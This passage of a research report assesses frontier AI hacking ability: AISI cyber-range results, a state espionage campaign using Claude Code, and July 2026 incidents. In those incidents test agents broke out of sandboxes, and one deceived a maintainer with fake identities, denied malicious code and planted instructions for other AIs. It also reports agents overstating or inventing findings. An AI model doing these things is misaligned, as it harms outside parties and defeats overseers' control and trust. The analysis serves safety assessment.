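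AISI then fits a curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared, which would multiply the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the trend did not depend on a single result. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

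Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would take nearly two years to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on AISI's curve, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

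A bigger token allowance cannot explain the jump either, because AISI applied the same 2.5-million-token limit to the new models. It also used a simple scaffold for these tests to compare models over time. The most likely explanation is that the models had improved. The Decoder reports that AISI attributes their better cyber skills to general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming rather than to hacking-specific training. That is plausible, but it does not explain why progress came faster than before. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

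It is also unclear how far above the trend they were. Estimating a horizon requires finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, and these models hardly failed. AISI's longest task was 12 hours, so the test could not show how quickly their reliability would decline on longer ones. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those. A different set of long tasks could have produced a noticeably higher or lower estimate.

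The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time as well. The simple scaffold also lowers the scores. Without a token limit, however, success rates across the whole test were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The time horizon is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is a poor estimate of the longest attack a model could carry out with ample resources.

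### A hardened network with no planned route in

The Last Ones contains many weaknesses that its designers planted, and an agent can succeed by finding them in a workable order. For a harder test, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network when none has been intentionally planted.

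Unlike a CTF, Zero Energy was not guaranteed to have a solution. Its designers had no attack in mind, so an agent could not succeed by working out what they intended.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate sections for corporate computers, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or digitally signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

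The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no credentials for the network. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove this by recovering a particular administrator's stored password data. AISI gave the agent this objective and no other guidance.

AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). All three models came from OpenAI, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work.

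| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

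A model that succeeds in all twelve runs could have a true success rate as low as about 76%. These results are still far more consistent than any on The Last Ones, where the best model failed four times in ten. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less. Since every run succeeded, the average cost per run was also the cost per success.

The costs cover only the use of the model. A human penetration test costs far more, starting at about 2,500 dollars, but that price also includes planning, supervision and a report.

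AISI found that the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems, rather than only applying known techniques. When a tool did not work or did not exist, they repaired it or built their own. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and regards it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

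This is very different from the agents that repeatedly changed one detail of a failed attack. Part of the difference may come from the range. The Last Ones contains planted weaknesses, so an agent has less need to invent new methods there. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same objective on Zero Energy and always failed, so needing new methods was not enough for the model to find them.

### Advantages the models had

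The most serious problem with the Zero Energy results is that a configuration error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Zorz quotes AISI's description of the error and notes that it gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results are therefore good evidence that the two Astra models could attack the hardened internal systems, but weak evidence that they could have broken into the network from outside.

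Real networks also contain configuration errors that a capable attacker would use, so the successes are legitimate, particularly in a test with no intended route. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same version of the range, the error also can't explain why two models succeeded and a third did not.

Another advantage was that nobody responded to the attack. The security software on the machines worked automatically, but there was no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for intrusions, so no person or AI system investigated alerts, shut down accounts or disconnected machines. The median run lasted more than 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days with GPT-6 Astra. A security team would have had a long time to notice the attack, though how often it would have done so is unknown.

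Other tests suggest that this matters. *AgentCyberRange*, a set of open ranges introduced in June 2026, included defenses such as honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract intruders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that the agents triggered honeypots, left warning signs for defenders and often failed in long chains of post-exploitation. Their results also varied from run to run. The paper concludes that the systems of the time could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. Its findings predate the Astra models, so they do not show how those models would cope with defenders.

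Irregular's more recent *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on short exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of network attacks and 100% of tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models were almost equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI's range could not have revealed this because no one was there to respond to alarms.

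Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's results, probably because the two organisations meant slightly different things by a hardened target. Zero Energy had strong controls, but AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Differences in budget and scaffold could also matter.

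The network differed from a typical company's in ways that had less predictable effects. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. It also had no real users and no old, half-forgotten systems. A real network's larger size and cloud services might make an attack harder, but careless users and old systems often make one easier. It is therefore unclear whether the result overstates or understates how well the models would do against an ordinary company.

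The goal was also narrow. Recovering one administrator's password data shows that the agent gained a high level of control, but a criminal would still have to find valuable data and copy it out, or cause some other damage. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Other limits may make the results understate what the models can do. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

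### How much came from the model

The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that the model matters. GPT-5.6 Sol was good at the individual skills, scoring 94% on Irregular's network exercises, but it never solved the range. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run that finished. The six-point difference on short exercises did not predict such a large gap on a long attack. Small improvements at each step add up over a long chain, but the newer models' ability to design experiments and repair tools probably mattered too.

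The exact share is uncertain, because a scaffold that suits one model can make another perform worse. Nobody has reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Zero Energy with a more elaborate scaffold, so better planning or memory might have made some of its failed runs succeed.

*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm had 18 models try to break into a live network, and that only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap. Whether elaborate scaffolds still help has been disputed for years, but here extra software clearly made up for a weaker model. A ranking of models in one scaffold can therefore be a bad guide to which of them are dangerous.

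Different token budgets also complicate the comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. Under that limit, a typical successful run would have stopped after about 3% of its tokens and counted as a failure. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget could have wrongly concluded that the model cannot complete the attack.

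AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test models from other developers. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC, which advises British organisations on security, responded on the day AISI published the results. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, argues that the progress of the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the centre as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The centre advised organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer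 systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

In Zero Energy, the Astra models got through a network that followed many recommended practices, so organisations with similar protections have good reason to reconsider how safe they are. The test gives much less evidence about the value of reducing internet exposure, because the router error let the models bypass the outward-facing computers. AISI also did not compare the range with a fully updated version, so the results do not show how many of the successful attacks faster updates would have stopped. Reducing exposure and updating faster are still sensible, since an agent that can attack a network for 168 dollars can try many networks, and those with exposed or outdated systems are likely to be the easiest to enter.

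## 2025 and 2026: agents acting on real systems

AISI's ranges represented fictional companies and had no human defenders on duty. Evidence from real systems fills part of that gap, and it comes from three different situations. In authorised tests, owners let agents attack their systems and can check each finding. In criminal and state attacks, people use agents against other people's systems, and investigators see only part of what happened. In the third situation, agents have left their assigned task and acted against people and organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

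### AISI's test of its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for faults in the institute's own cloud-based research platform. The target was a staging copy, which developers use to test changes. It held no real data but had the same defences as the live platform, and the faults the models found applied to both. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or credentials, so the exercise, like AISI's ranges, did not include the initial break-in from outside.

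The staff tried three approaches. They asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code, and they ran an autonomous agent in the staging copy to look for information that a researcher should not be able to read. They also had a security researcher work with a coding agent. The security researcher approved each of the agent's actions before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand.

Several models found and exploited critical flaws that AISI had not known about. One flaw, in how the platform kept its users apart, let an ordinary user chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with an agent found this route. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole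 project used less than £1,000.

This is good evidence that the models' ability to connect several steps carries over from simulated networks to a real cloud system. But the evidence comes from a single platform, and AISI does not say how often the models failed.

The source-code review produced the most reports that the model rated high or critical, and also the most false alarms. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported faults were less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were harmless because of protections elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. AISI sometimes had a second model filter the reports, but its engineers still had to compare the findings with the code and the running system.

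The review was the easiest approach to start but took the most human time, much of it from the most experienced engineers. The £1,000 does not include their salaries. The two approaches that took more work to set up gave more conclusive results, probably because an agent that acts on a system can observe when a guess is wrong, whereas one that only reads code gets no such feedback.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

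Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

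Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. They explored the networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to the group. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign against a target.

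The human operator spent little time on approvals. In one example, the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and analysing a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review.

The 80% to 90% figure is an estimate based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the human share would be larger if the operators also did some of the work elsewhere. The figure measures how much of the work the agents did, not how well they could have managed alone, because an operator who makes only five decisions in a campaign may still determine whether it succeeds.

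The Express Tribune pointed out that Anthropic had not released the technical data outsiders would need to fully confirm its account. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Researchers had found the same problem in laboratory traces, and AISI's engineers met a milder form of it in reviews of their source code. A false report wastes an attacker's time and may lead to a pointless login attempt that defenders could detect.

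The campaign relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. The group itself built a scaffold that connected those tools to the model, tracked progress over several days and divided the work among several copies of Claude. Nobody has reported how the same model would have done without the scaffold, so it is unclear from this case how much the model and the scaffold each contributed.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

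A year later, an attack apparently needed even less human involvement. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from 25 September. According to the researchers who discovered the attack, the hacker had nothing more to do after starting the agents. The agents got into about 100 companies and used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

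That is a success rate of roughly 8%, which would be low on most of the tests researchers use. But each attempt cost only about $4, so the attacker paid about $50 per break-in. When an attacker does not care which targets it gets into, an agent's success rate on a single target is therefore a poor guide to the damage the agent can do.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post from November 2026, reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined scaffolds made for authorised testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks put services out of action. Others gave the attackers a foothold that agents or people could use later, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven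 Attacks*.

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that these agents exploited, and the agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new abilities. Martin reports that the agents' advantages were that they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. The NCSC judged that good ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The phrase "marked rise" does not indicate the size of the increase, and part of the increase may come from organisations paying more attention to AI.

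The NCSC had expected an increase in cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes the increase to old, tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find on a huge scale, rather than to new forms of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

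This seems to conflict with the results from AISI's hardest range, where OpenAI's newest models worked out new methods and built their own tools. The likely explanation is that attackers did not need such skills in the autumn. Forgotten passwords and unprotected services are common, and a cheap model is enough to exploit them.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

In all these attacks, a person had told the agents whom to attack. In July 2026, AISI found that some of its own test agents had chosen real targets on their own. The institute was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The agents ran on machines isolated from AISI's other systems but had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

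In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents went outside the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, by AISI's count.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 left the task in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in general because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

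In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. According to the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent appeared to believe, wrongly, that the project was connected to its task. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems.

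GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used an access token left behind by another company's agent, opened accounts with outside services and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The server did not work as intended, and there was no evidence that anyone else's system had contacted it.

### Why the agents left their task

AISI concludes that the agents did all this to solve the range. No one had told them to deceive anybody. They kept searching for ways to reach this difficult goal and found some that involved real people.

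In a number of runs, an incorrect prompt made this worse by leading the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and less acceptable solutions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

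AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not specify how the agents could use the internet. It also did not forbid them to deceive people. Clearer instructions might have helped, since a simple rule against cheating had greatly reduced cheating on *Cybench* puzzles, but AISI has not reported testing this.

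AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely they would be elsewhere. Its analysis found mixed evidence on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. No agent tried to break out of its isolated machine or attack AISI's own systems, and the investigation found no real-world harm.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome unsurprising because AISI had provided internet access and disabled the filters. Those choices made the incident possible, but they do not fully explain why some agents behaved this way, since the agents in the other 112 runs did nothing similar.

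### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had a more damaging incident in the same month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests on *ExploitGym* in which agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model.

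The agents were looking for answers to their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Most of the agents already had the right flag but kept going because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. It did not, so the later break-ins could not have improved their scores.

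OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake at Irregular, which ran the test environment, gave them a connection. OpenAI reports a similar incident with its own models, also in Irregular's environment.

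The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified that it had reached a real company and continued anyway. Mythos 5 inferred that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation. A newer, unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

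Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That view is reasonable where the model had good grounds to think everything was simulated, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the system was real.

### Persistence and permission

Agents in laboratory tests often failed because they gave up too soon or kept repeating an attack that did not work. The agents in the July incidents instead kept finding new approaches, which AISI's hardest range rewards, but they were not authorized to try some of them.

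The agent loop does little to prevent unauthorized actions on real systems. The agent can learn from an observation whether an action worked, but seldom whether it was allowed. If a stolen password opens a database, the result looks much the same whether the database is simulated or belongs to a real company, and either way the agent appears to be making progress. Limits have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's training, its instructions, or controls in the scaffold and the network.

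After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on *ExploitGym*. Using ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. So the software around the model affects how far an agent goes beyond its task, as well as how many tasks it solves. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. AISI now runs additional checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route.

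### What stopped the agents

The real cases offer some evidence of whether anybody would notice an agent at work, and it is mixed.

| Case | What detected or stopped the agents | What failed to |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cloud test | Advanced monitoring flagged some of the more aggressive activity | A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity |
| AISI's July incident | A human reviewer refused the malicious code; general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic | AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened |
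| OpenAI's incident | A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July | Staff had seen early signs in late May, but the wider risk went unrecognised |
| Anthropic's incidents | A public software registry automatically removed a malicious package after about an hour | The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins |

The NCSC considers the agents in the autumn attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though Martin notes that it also warns future versions may be quieter. AISI's cloud test suggests that noise helps an organisation detect an attack only if it has suitable monitoring.

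In AISI's July incident, besides the reviewer who refused the code, a member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

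Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detection after an incident would not be enough (Muncaster, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026). Later that month, the NCSC advised organisations to limit what their agents can reach, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026). OpenAI's experience supports this advice. It already had software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

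The model safeguards that hinder attackers sometimes hinder defenders too. When Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help against the July attack, the model refused. Forlini reports that the company then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help fight off the agents.
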